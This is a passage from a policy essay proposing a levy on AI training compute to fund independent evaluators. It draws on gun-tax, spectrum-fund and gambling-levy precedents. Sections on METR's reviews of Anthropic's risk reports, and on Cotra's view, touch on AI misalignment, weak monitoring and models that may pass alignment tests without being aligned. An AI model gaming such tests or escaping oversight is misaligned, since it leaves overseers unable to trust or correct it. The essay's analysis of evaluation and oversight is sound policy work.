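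| Total | | $100 million |

The total is about ten times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. Staff costs make up almost two-thirds of it, so pay affects it most. If evaluators had to pay twice as much to attract people from AI developers, the total would rise to $165 million. It would fall to $80 million if the law required developers to give evaluators free access to their models.

Testing more models would also cost more, but not in proportion, because the same new test can work on many of them. Epoch AI's projection implies nearly 60 new models a year between 2027 and 2030. Testing 60 a year would cost about $190 million on these assumptions, less than twice as much as testing 20.

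### What one training run would raise

A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million if chips rent for $2 an hour. A 10% levy on that run would raise $13.9 million, and a 1% levy $1.4 million. Covering the $100 million budget would take about seven such runs a year at 10%, or 72 at 1%. The 10% levy is equivalent to $13.90 per 10^20 operations.

The $139 million figure is probably low, because it assumes that the chips run at 40% of their top speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15% to 35% for the main stage of training at two Chinese developers, and chip prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. With those ranges, a 10^26-operation run would cost between about $120 million and $560 million. A percentage levy could therefore charge one developer more than four times as much as another for the same number of operations,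 while a fixed charge per operation would charge them the same amount.

The largest runs also use far more than 10^26 operations. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI had earlier predicted that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A 10% levy on a single run of that size would raise the whole $100 million. With an annual allowance of 10^26 operations for each company, these larger runs would have to provide most of the money.

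### What developers actually spend

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra reports that Anthropic amended the filing a week later to add the third quarter, which brought the nine-month total to $18.8 billion. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for 2026 will be about $29 billion.

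Only part of this would be taxable, because it includes the cost of running models for customers. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models, so research and training took about 60% of the total. Anthropic's sales have grown greatly since then, so half, or about $14 billion, is a safer guess for 2026.

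OpenAI spends more, with planned computing expenses of about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving customers and research and development, which includes training. The same split in 2026 would put about $25 billion into research and development.

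A rough check on the 2025 figures gives a similar result. If OpenAI spent a third of $50 billion on computing that year, about $8 billion would have gone to research and training. TechSpot reports that $10.6 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its main suppliers of computing power. The two numbers measure slightly different things, but they are close enough to make the estimate believable.

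OpenAI and Anthropic together would therefore spend about $39 billion on research and training compute in 2026. According to Epoch AI's central estimates, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division used slightly more computing power than those two companies at the end of 2025, though nobody outside them knows how much of it went to training. A cautious estimate for all five is $50 billion.

A levy would need its own reporting rules, because a tax collector would need better information than the public gets. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so nobody can use its public accounts to check its computing bill against what those suppliers received.

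#### Final runs or all training

The yield depends heavily on whether the levy covers all of a developer's experiments or only the final run that produces a finished model. Before a final run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, creates training data, and trains some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. Three companies are too few to establish a general rule, and the margins of error are wide, but each company spent most of the money on other work.

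If final runs account for 10% of $50 billion in total spending, a levy on them alone would have a base of $5 billion. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because developers keep their chips busier during a final run than during experiments. A charge per operation that excluded experiments would therefore lose somewhat less than 90% of its revenue.

There is a good case for including experimental runs in the levy. If they were exempt, a developer could avoid paying by calling a long training run an experiment, which is much easier than hiding the run. A model that the company never releases can also still be dangerous.

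| Situation | Taxable spending | Yield at 0.2% | Yield at 1% | Yield at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five developers pay on all research and training | $50 billion | $100 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Anthropic pauses | $36 billion | $72 million | $360 million | $3.6 billion |
| OpenAI pauses, or half of all spending escapes the levy | $25 billion | $50 million | $250 million | $2.5 billion |
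| Only final runs count | $5 billion | $10 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| Only final runs count, and half escape | $2.5 billion | $5 million | $25 million | $250 million |

A levy on all research and training could cover the $100 million budget at a rate of 0.2%, while a levy on final runs would need 2%. If half the taxable spending escaped the levy, the rates would have to double to 0.4% and 4%. The gun tax's 10% rate, applied to the broader base, would raise 50 times what the evaluators in this example could use.

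A pause by one company may be less likely than a pause by several. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company but won't slow its development unless the whole industry does. If its competitors take the same view, the companies will either all keep paying or all pause together, and a joint pause would leave the levy with almost no income.

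### Economists' objections to compute taxes

Most public debate about compute taxes concerns much larger ones. PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes proposals to tax data centers or tokens to make up for jobs lost to AI. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wants the money to go directly to ordinary people. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, has called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation".

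The economist Brian Albrecht quotes Johnson to disagree with him. Albrecht's essay *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026) relies mainly on a theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which implies that governments should tax what people finally buy rather than the goods businesses use to make other goods. Taxing those inputs pushes businesses toward more expensive ways of producing things, so the economy gets less out of the same resources. Businesses already use computing power to discover drugs, forecast the weather and detect fraud, and a compute tax would make all of this more expensive.

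Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood reach a similar conclusion in a Brookings Institution study. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes them as saying that taxing AI computing resources "would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Korinek and Lockwood are more sympathetic to taxing the AI services that consumers buy, with an exemption for sales between businesses. Such a tax is close to the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose and would have the same gaps as a way to fund testing.

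The theorem applies to a safety levy because businesses use training compute to make other things. But it doesn't show how much harm a small tax would do, and its basic version assumes that production doesn't hurt bystanders, while people who want AI models tested worry that it does.

Albrecht also argues that a compute tax would grow as it passed through the supply chain, and says that a 10% tariff on car parts can become a 30% tax on the finished car. A levy on training would not build up like this, because the developer would owe it only once.

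#### The loss from a small levy

A standard approximation shows why the rate matters so much:

economic loss ≈ ½ × elasticity × rate² × taxable spending

The loss is the value, beyond its cost, of the training that developers give up because of the levy. The elasticity is the percentage by which they reduce training when its cost rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 1 and taxable spending of $50 billion, a 1% levy would raise $500 million and cause a loss of $2.5 million. A 10% levy would raise ten times as much, $5 billion, but cause a hundred times the loss, $250 million.

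At the 0.2% rate needed to fund the evaluation budget, the loss would be only about $100,000. Raising the same $100 million from final runs alone would require a 2% rate and cause a loss of about $1 million.

By this reasoning the base should be as broad as possible, but limiting the levy to frontier developers is worth a slightly larger loss. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year and that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers. A 0.01% tax on all that spending would raise $100 million with hardly any loss, but it would cover many businesses that never train a frontier model. It would also raise Albrecht's question of what counts as taxable computing, since a graphics chip can render a video game and a phone can correct spelling.

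Developers might also respond more strongly than this calculation assumes. Albrecht expects a tax in the United States to push training to Canada or the Gulf states. But even with an elasticity of 10, a 0.2% levy would reduce taxable training by only 2% and cause a loss of about $1 million.

A more serious weakness is that the formula counts only the effects on developers and their customers. Albrecht suggests that training may also benefit other people, because competitors learn from it and businesses invent new uses for it, although he is skeptical of arguments that rest on such side effects. With an elasticity of 1, the 0.2% levy would reduce training by $100 million. If each dollar of training brought other people 50 cents of benefit, they would lose $50 million, 500 times the loss in the formula. If each dollar instead did them 50 cents of harm, they would gain $50 million. Nobody has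 a reliable estimate of either amount. Only someone who thinks the harms of extra training at least roughly match its benefits to outsiders can be confident that the levy costs society little.

Korinek's objection that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money" is about funding very large programs such as a universal basic income. An amount too small for that would be more than enough to test AI models. But a 0.2% levy would barely slow automation, so its supporters can't use Johnson's argument. It also wouldn't address Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson's concern that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one that earns the same revenue with machines. He would rather correct that imbalance than invent a new tax. Congress could correct it and still need a way to pay evaluators.

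### Who should set the rate

Congress could write the rate into law, as it did for guns, but the rate would soon be wrong. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) finds that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. If all taxable spending grew that fast, a 0.2% levy that raised $100 million in 2026 would raise $900 million in 2028. The cost of testing would rise too, but probably much more slowly.

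A fixed charge per operation would avoid the price effects that pushed up gun tax receipts in 2021. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed a fall in its third-quarter profit margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, and a percentage levy would have taken more from the company for the same amount of training. But a fixed charge would also become outdated, because computing usually gets cheaper as chips improve. If the cost of an operation halved, a charge that had been 1% of the cost would become 2%. Most fixed per-unit taxes have the opposite problem. The Congressional Budget Office expects federal excise taxes to shrink relative to the economy over the next decade, mainly because some of the largest are fixed amounts per unit that don't rise with inflation.

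Congress could instead define the purpose of the levy and let an agency calculate the rate each year. The agency would set an evaluation budget, subtract any money left over, and divide the result by the taxable spending on training it expected. If the budget rose to $130 million while taxable spending tripled to $150 billion, the rate would fall from 0.2% to about 0.09%.

Developers' contracts would help the agency make its forecast. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the lower end of the company's commitments at $542 billion, with some contracts lasting up to 20 years. Sacra reports that the amended filing raised the total to about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the year after September 30. The agency would still have to estimate how much of that would go to training.

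#### The Supreme Court's decision on agency-set charges

Opponents would probably object that only Congress can set a tax. The Supreme Court considered a similar objection in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. Telecommunications companies must pay a percentage of their interstate and international revenue into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), not Congress, sets the percentage, recalculating it every quarter to match the fund's expected costs. Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, argued that Congress had given away its power to tax.

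The Court upheld the system by six votes to three. Congress had told the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for the fund's programs, and the majority read this as forbidding the agency to collect more than the programs needed. Congress had also described whom the programs should serve and what kinds of service they should support. The majority saw no need for a maximum rate or amount, partly because Congress could set one too high to constrain the agency.

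A compute levy could follow the same pattern. The law would name the companies that pay, describe the testing, and tell the agency to collect no more than the testing requires. It should probably include a maximum rate, because three justices dissented and developers would want some protection. With a maximum of 1%, the levy could still raise $100 million if taxable spending fell from $50 billion to $10 billion.

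The Universal Service Fund has no maximum rate, and its rate rose from about 6% in 2000 to more than 36% in 2025 as customers moved from long-distance calls to internet services that did not pay into the fund. If some AI developers found ways to avoid a levy with no maximum rate, an agency that had to raise a fixed amount would charge the others more, which would give them a stronger reason to avoid it too.

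The agency could also set the rate too low. Officials who thought AI risks were imaginary might approve a budget near zero and set the rate to match. The law could prevent this by setting a minimum budget, or by continuing the previous year's budget unless the agency publicly justified a cut.

### Saving for a slowdown

An annual rate adjustment can't help much if all the developers stop training at once, because even a high rate raises nothing when there is nothing to tax, so evaluators would need savings. Gun tax receipts show how well savings could work. If Congress had limited spending from the wildlife fund to $900 million a year, the excess receipts from fiscal 2021 to 2024 would have come to about $688 million. Receipts in fiscal 2025 were about $99 million below that limit, so the savings could have covered similar shortfalls for nearly seven years, but the fund would have paid for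 less conservation work during the boom.

For AI, a reserve of $200 million would pay for the evaluation budget for two years without any new income. If half the taxable spending escaped the levy and the agency didn't change the rate, the reserve would cover the shortfall for four years. Setting the rate at 0.3% instead of 0.2% would raise an extra $50 million a year at 2026 levels of spending, enough to build the reserve in four years. In case a slowdown came sooner, Congress could lend the fund the $200 million at the start and let developers repay it through the higher rate. The agency could lower the rate once the loan was repaid.

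## Getting the money to independent evaluators

Before tax revenue reserved for a purpose can reach its recipients, Congress has to release it from the Treasury and somebody has to decide how much each recipient gets. Wildlife agencies waited more than a decade for a dependable release, although the 1937 Act already contained a formula for dividing the money. A compute levy could copy the way Congress eventually released the gun tax revenue, but it would need a different way of dividing the money, because AI evaluators have little in common with state governments.

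### How Congress left money in the fund

The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only through an appropriation, a law that permits the government to spend it. The 1937 Act authorized an appropriation but did not make one, so about two-thirds of the first year's receipts stayed in the fund.

Congress gave the program a permanent appropriation on August 31, 1951, but it covered only new receipts and did not release the money Congress had held back earlier. A provision of August 12, 1955, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Wildlife Restoration*, authorized Congress to appropriate 20% of this backlog each year, starting in fiscal 1956. The 20% applied to the balance on the day the provision became law, so five equal payments would clear it by fiscal 1960. Wildlife agencies may therefore have waited 22 years for some of the tax that gun makers paid in 1938.

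The main funding section of the wildlife law still describes the receipts only as "authorized to be appropriated". The words that make the payment automatic are in the 1951 act, so someone copying the wildlife law could easily miss them. A law creating a compute levy should appropriate the receipts in the same section that creates the fund.

It should also settle who gets the interest. Congress directed interest on the wildlife fund to wetlands conservation until a set date, when the states would start to receive it instead. It then postponed that date twice, from 2006 to 2016 and then to 2026. An AI fund with a $200 million reserve would earn $8 million a year at 4% interest, enough to pay 16 evaluators at the $500,000 each assumed earlier.

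### A year's delay and an automatic cut

States receive gun tax money in the fiscal year after the Treasury collects it. According to *Guns, Excise Taxes, and Wildlife Restoration* (Corn and Gravelle, 2013), the Fish and Wildlife Service makes a preliminary division each October and a final one in February. Because of the delay, the Service divides money the government already has, so a bad forecast cannot leave it short. The delay also gives state agencies some warning before a fall in gun sales reduces their budgets.

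The same delay would help AI evaluators in a slowdown, because they would still have the next year's money if developers stopped training at the end of a fiscal year. But if developers began paying a levy in October 2027, evaluators would get nothing until October 2028. Developers could train nearly 60 models above New York's threshold during that first year, according to the projection used for the evaluation budget. Half of the $200 million start-up loan suggested for the reserve would pay for testing that year.

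Automatic budget cuts can reduce even permanent appropriations. A 2011 law required spending cuts across many programs if Congress failed to agree on other ways to reduce the deficit. Congress did not agree, and the cuts took effect in March 2013, at 5.1% for programs like Pittman-Robertson. The White House budget office expected to withhold $21 million from the wildlife fund, based on spending of $413 million. The Fish and Wildlife Service had reported collections of $555 million for the previous year, and 5.1% of that would be about $28 million. Corn and Gravelle could not explain the difference and were unsure whether the states would get the withheld money later.

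Gun makers kept paying the full tax during the automatic spending cuts of 2013. State wildlife agencies and hunting groups reasonably objected that cuts meant to reduce government spending were holding back money hunters had paid for conservation. Congress has since extended these automatic cuts into the 2030s. It can exempt a program by name, and exempting a $100 million AI fund would protect about $5 million a year at the 2013 rate.

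### An account without its own tax

In December 2000, Congress added a second account to the wildlife fund, the Wildlife Conservation and Restoration Account. It covered a wider range of animals, including species that nobody hunts or fishes, and would pay the same state agencies up to 75% of their costs. Each state would have to write a conservation strategy within five years.

The 1937 Act protects only hunters' license fees from diversion, but Congress drafted this account's safeguard more carefully. To receive money from it, a state had to leave all of its wildlife agency's existing conservation revenue in place, because Congress wanted the federal money to add to state spending and "not serve as a substitute" for it. This is a true maintenance-of-effort rule, and a compute levy could borrow it almost word for word.

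But Congress gave the new account no tax of its own. It appropriated $50 million for fiscal 2001 and nothing more as of October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. Over the same period, the same agencies received billions of dollars from the gun tax. Bills in the 2021–2022 Congress would have put $850 million into the account in their first year, rising to $1.3 billion a year by the fourth. Supporters cited more than 12,000 species that could end up on the federal endangered list. Congress did not pass the bills, partly because members disagreed about where the money should come from.

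The two programs also differ in ways besides the tax. Hunters and gun makers lobby for the older one, and Congress has paid for some work on other species through separate grants that it votes on each year. Still, they share a fund, a federal administrator and a set of recipients, and only the one with a tax and a permanent appropriation has had a steady income. Supporters of AI testing have reason to be wary of a bill that creates an evaluation fund first and leaves the revenue for later.

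### Dividing the money among the states

The formula for the main wildlife program uses two facts about each state:

state's share = ½ × share of total area + ½ × share of paid hunting-license holders

A state with 2% of the country's area and 4% of its license holders would get 3%, or about $20 million of the $679 million for wildlife restoration in fiscal 2026. The U.S. Code then limits each state's share to between 0.5% and 5% of the total. The license count is from two years earlier and gives visiting hunters the same weight as residents.

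The limits greatly change some states' shares. Alaska has roughly a sixth of the country's area, so area alone would entitle it to more than 8% of the money, but the cap limits it to $33,964,278. Delaware receives the minimum of $3,396,428, a tenth as much, although Alaska is more than 250 times as large. Texas is also at the cap, and seven other states are at the minimum. Maryland is within $1,435 of the minimum.

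| State | Wildlife restoration, fiscal 2026 | Basic hunter education, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | $33,964,278 (maximum) | $1,551,177 (minimum) |
| Texas | $33,964,278 (maximum) | $4,653,531 (maximum) |
| Pennsylvania | $25,701,095 | $4,653,531 (maximum) |
| Maryland | $3,397,863 | $4,280,366 |
| Massachusetts | $3,396,428 (minimum) | $4,653,531 (maximum) |
| Delaware | $3,396,428 (minimum) | $1,551,177 (minimum) |

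The 1937 Act set its limits in dollars, and Congress replaced them with percentages in 1946. A minimum fixed in dollars that seemed generous when the tax raised $3 million would be negligible today.

The basic hunter education money comes from half of the tax on handguns, bows and arrows. The Service divides it among the states by population, with each state getting between 1% and 3%. Massachusetts has many people and little land, so it gets the minimum for wildlife and the maximum for hunter education. A further $8 million a year pays for hunter education and for building shooting ranges.

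States generally have to pay a quarter of each project's cost, though the federal share can reach 90% for public target ranges. Delaware needs about $1.1 million of its own money to use its whole wildlife allocation for 2026, and Alaska needs about $11.3 million. This matching requirement gives states a reason to turn down projects they don't value, but a state in financial trouble can lose federal money just when it needs it. Corn and Gravelle warned in 2013 that some states might be unable to use all of their growing allocations.

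The Service chooses the recipients of a small part of the fund. It can spend $3 million a year on projects that help many states at once, and another $5 million on recruiting hunters and target shooters. Nonprofit groups can apply, and no applicant has to provide matching funds. The Service chooses from a list of preferred projects drawn up by a committee of state wildlife directors. So the recipients strongly influence even these awards, which total less than 1% of what the states receive by formula.

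### What the formula gains and loses

Because a formula sets each state's share, federal officials have little power to reward friends or punish critics. The Interior Secretary cannot reduce a state's share to punish it for having a governor from the other party or a wildlife director who opposed a federal policy. The Service must still approve projects and could delay them, but the money would remain reserved for that state for up to two years. State agencies can therefore hire permanent staff without first seeking the favor of federal officials.

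The formula also doesn't account for how much money a state needs or how well it spends it. Hawaii has more endangered species than any other state but gets the minimum share. A state's share the next year doesn't rise if it restores a species cheaply or fall if its project fails. The forty states between the minimum and maximum can increase their share fastest by selling more hunting licenses, which doesn't help species that aren't hunted, such as most songbirds.

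Congress could accept these faults because every state had a wildlife agency with land and animals to look after, so even badly divided money was likely to pay for some conservation. There is no comparable set of state agencies for evaluating AI, and giving each state $2 million to test frontier models would create fifty teams too small to do the work.

A formula based on the evaluators themselves would invite manipulation. If the government paid them by number of staff, they would hire people they didn't need. If it paid by number of tests, they would run easy ones, and if it paid by number of dangers found, they would exaggerate. A guaranteed minimum share would be worse, because an evaluator could split into two organizations and collect it twice, or a developer could help friendly researchers set up a new evaluator. Pittman-Robertson avoids this problem because its money goes to states,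 and neither states nor gun companies can create new ones.

Applying the state match to AI evaluators would also do harm. Wildlife agencies can pay their quarter of project costs from license fees or state taxes. A small nonprofit that had to find a quarter of its budget elsewhere might well ask the developers it was testing, or donors who had invested in those developers.

Someone therefore has to choose the evaluators. Developers could use that power to pick lenient evaluators, and officials could use it to pick obedient ones. Even evaluators chosen honestly would achieve little if they could not see enough of the model to judge it.

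### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments several times, with different amounts of access. In October 2025, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. For a review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

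The reviewers had less access for the next published review. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

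The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. But they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version contained examples, missing from the public one, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public report would probably have been too optimistic.

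The reviewers had no raw data or experiments of their own to check the report against. If Anthropic's staff had overlooked a warning sign or misread a test result, a review based only on the report would be unlikely to catch the mistake.

Anthropic had promised much more five days before the review, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and had roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up any veto over their findings, but it can still require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

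#### What the deeper access added

METR's first high-access results, published on November 5, concern how much AI is speeding up AI research. This matters because a developer whose models help build their successors could develop new ones faster than anyone can test them. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models of mid-July. But they thought those models might already have crossed a threshold meant to give early warning. They had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data, so they could form their own view of the threshold instead of only judging Anthropic's argument.

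The public learned much less than METR did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. That worry is plausible, and a safety group might share it, but a company could also give the same reason to hide something embarrassing. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

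Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check it. Much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so another expert who saw it might disagree with METR. A public body that distributed levy money could reduce this problem by receiving the unredacted report in confidence and settling disputes over what to publish, so that the developer could argue for a redaction but not impose one.

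#### Whether METR is independent

In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive promised to bring in evaluators, the blogger SE Gyges replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and was too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would have to step aside.

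The comparison with accountants is useful but a little unfair, because accounting firms can draw on a large profession, while most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked with developers, studied with their staff or socialized with them. A rule excluding all of them would leave very few evaluators. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic also count in its favor. It suggested that a warning threshold had been crossed, which an evaluator that wanted only to please the company would not have done.

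SE Gyges makes a stronger case about authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom U.S. bank regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and national banks pay for their supervision through compulsory fees whether or not they like the findings. Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement. For that reason alone, METR's work at Anthropic doesn't meet the strict definition of independent evaluation, even if the company pays it nothing.

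Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. A developer willing to host evaluators may be more open to a levy than one that isn't, but Congress should be careful about letting a developer set the rules for how others inspect it.

### Three ways to choose the evaluators

A levy could pay a government institute to do the testing, a grant council to fund researchers, or a public body to assign private evaluators to each developer.

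| | Can developers choose their evaluators? | How could officials interfere? | How would evaluators get access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | No, though they can lobby its leaders | Replace its leaders, change its priorities or hold back a report | Relatively easily, since it can guard secrets and use classified information |
| Grant council with peer review | No, but reviewers may have ties to them | Appoint friendly members or narrow the topics it funds | With difficulty, because it would fund many separate teams |
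| Assignment of accredited evaluators | No, if the body assigns them by lot | Remove strict evaluators from the list | Through a legal right that comes with each assignment |

#### A government institute

The United States and Britain already have government institutes that test models. Staff with security clearances can check whether a model contains dangerous information that only weapons experts are supposed to have, and developers have less reason to fear that a government institute will leak their secrets to a competitor. The institutes can also keep people working on a subject for years without making them apply for grants.

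Guaranteed funding would not protect the institute from political interference, since new leaders could still redirect its staff. The government is also a large customer for AI, and officials who want a new model for the military may not welcome a report that delays it. Congress could reduce these risks by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the institute to publish its findings by a deadline, though a president determined to remove the director might still succeed.

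#### A grant council

A grant council would ask researchers to propose projects and have other experts score the proposals through peer review. Governments already fund most academic science this way. This method would suit the development of new tests, which took up $40 million of the $100 million evaluation budget, because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. A council can fund several and drop the bad ones.

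The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a good reason to spend heavily on this kind of research. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because no one has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to pass them. Auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what correct accounts look like. There is no comparable standard yet for measuring the risk of losing control of a model, so a levy that paid only for audits could buy many confident reports based on weak tests.

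Peer review is too slow for funding tests of a particular model, however. Applying for a grant and waiting for a decision often takes six months or more, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Ties between reviewers and developers are also a problem, because so many people in the field have worked for an AI company. A council can require reviewers to declare their interests and can recruit some from other fields, such as aviation safety or cryptography, who would know less about AI but have no ties to its developers.

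Access to the models is an even harder problem. If a council funded forty university teams, few developers would want to give all of them their model's parameters, because a thief would need to break into only one laboratory. But Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told a conference in October that repeating another team's test may require access to the parameters. She also noted that testing a model alone can miss what it does with the software around it, since better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The council could address the security problem by paying for a few secure facilities where researchers take turns, as astronomers do with telescopes.

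#### Assigned evaluators

Under the third arrangement, a public body would keep a list of accredited evaluators, assign them to developers and pay them from the levy. The Gujarat pollution experiment is the closest evidence that this can make evaluators more honest. Each assignment could give the evaluator a legal right to see specified data, test the model before release and interview staff.

A lottery works only if enough organizations qualify. If only three did, every developer would soon know all of them, and a company that disliked its evaluator would need to wait only a year or two for another. Assignments of about three years would give new evaluators time to learn a company's systems, and staggering the dates would avoid changing every team at once.

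Accreditation also requires a standard, so Cotra's objection applies here too. A public body can check whether an evaluator has competent staff, good security and no shares in the developer, but it can't yet check whether the evaluator's tests for deception work. The body might therefore accredit evaluators for their independence and competence and let them choose their own methods, provided they publish them.

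In a related proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that the government authorize several private bodies to set safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over harm their customers caused by misusing their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and the government would oversee them to prevent them from weakening their standards to attract developers.

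Ball argues that several approaches to governing AI should compete because nobody knows which is best. He also thinks that government regulators adapt too slowly. Both points have merit, and a levy could fund several evaluators with different methods for the same reasons. But a developer in his system would have the same incentive to choose leniency as one that hires its own auditor. Government overseers would have to notice this, and Ball doubts that they can keep up. Assigning evaluators at random would keep the variety of methods while removing the developer's choice.

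Ball also argues for regulating whole companies instead of individual models, because models change almost weekly and may soon learn continuously. The same reasoning applies to evaluators' access. An evaluator with a right to test only one finished model could miss a more dangerous version in internal use, so the right should also cover the developer's practices and unreleased models.

### Britain's gambling levy

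Britain recently replaced voluntary payments with a compulsory levy on gambling, another industry whose critics wanted independent research. Gambling companies previously had to contribute to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm as a condition of their licenses, but there was no minimum, and some gave as little as £1 a year. They could also choose which approved organization received the money, and most of it went to the charity GambleAware.

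The system produced unpredictable funding and a lot of distrust. Many researchers would not take money that depended on the industry's goodwill. In 2022 the health service in England decided to stop accepting the industry's money, partly because some patients were uncomfortable using clinics that gambling companies helped fund. The research was less useful because people suspected that the donations influenced it, whether or not they did.

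The compulsory levy began in April 2025. Online gambling companies pay 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, the money customers stake minus their winnings. Casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%, and some other businesses pay as little as 0.1%. The government charges online companies more because it associates their products with more harm and shops and casinos have higher fixed costs. Companies have no say in who receives the money.

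The Gambling Commission, a public regulator, collects the gambling levy. The government allocates half of the money to treatment through the health service, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. UK Research and Innovation, the national funder of science, runs the research program and awards grants through peer review.

Companies made their first payments in the autumn of 2025. The levy raised about £120 million, compared with a forecast of £100 million and the roughly £50 million a year that companies had previously donated to GambleAware. It also took the choice of recipients away from the industry. Some charities warned that their old grants would run out before the new ones arrived, and GambleAware itself planned to close by the end of March 2026. It is too early to tell whether the levy has reduced gambling harm, because new research programs take years to produce results and treatment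 can improve while other changes in the industry make the underlying problem worse.

AI testing today is somewhat like British gambling research before the levy, because companies decide whom to invite and on what terms. But compulsory funding would solve less of the problem in AI, since an evaluator can do little with a model it isn't allowed to examine. A clinic can treat gambling addiction without a betting company's cooperation. Gambling researchers, though, often need companies' customer betting records, and the levy gave them no automatic right to those.

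### Dividing a $100 million levy

Congress could set aside a fixed share of the money for each purpose, as Britain does, and choose a different kind of recipient for each. The shares could start from the earlier budget, in which testing teams and their use of models came to $45 million. That money could go to assigned evaluators. Developing new tests and renting chips for research also came to $45 million, which a grant council could award. The remaining $10 million was for secure offices, outside specialists and administration. A government institute could provide some of these for all recipients.

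Fixed shares would keep each kind of work from losing money to the others. An administration that distrusted the grant council could not move the council's money to a friendlier institute without asking Congress, and a leadership crisis at one body would not stop the others from operating. But the shares could become outdated. For example, if researchers found reliable tests for deception, more money should go to using them and less to inventing others. Congress might therefore allow the public body to move up to ten percentage points between purposes each year, provided it published its reasons.

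The levy also needs a rule for unspent money. A state that leaves its wildlife money unused for two years loses it to a federal program for migratory birds. The deadline encourages states to start projects, and wildlife agencies can usually find worthwhile ones, such as restoring a marsh. A grant council with too few good proposals would be under pressure to fund bad ones before the year ended, so its unspent money should go into the reserve instead.

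## Checking that payers pay and recipients spend it properly

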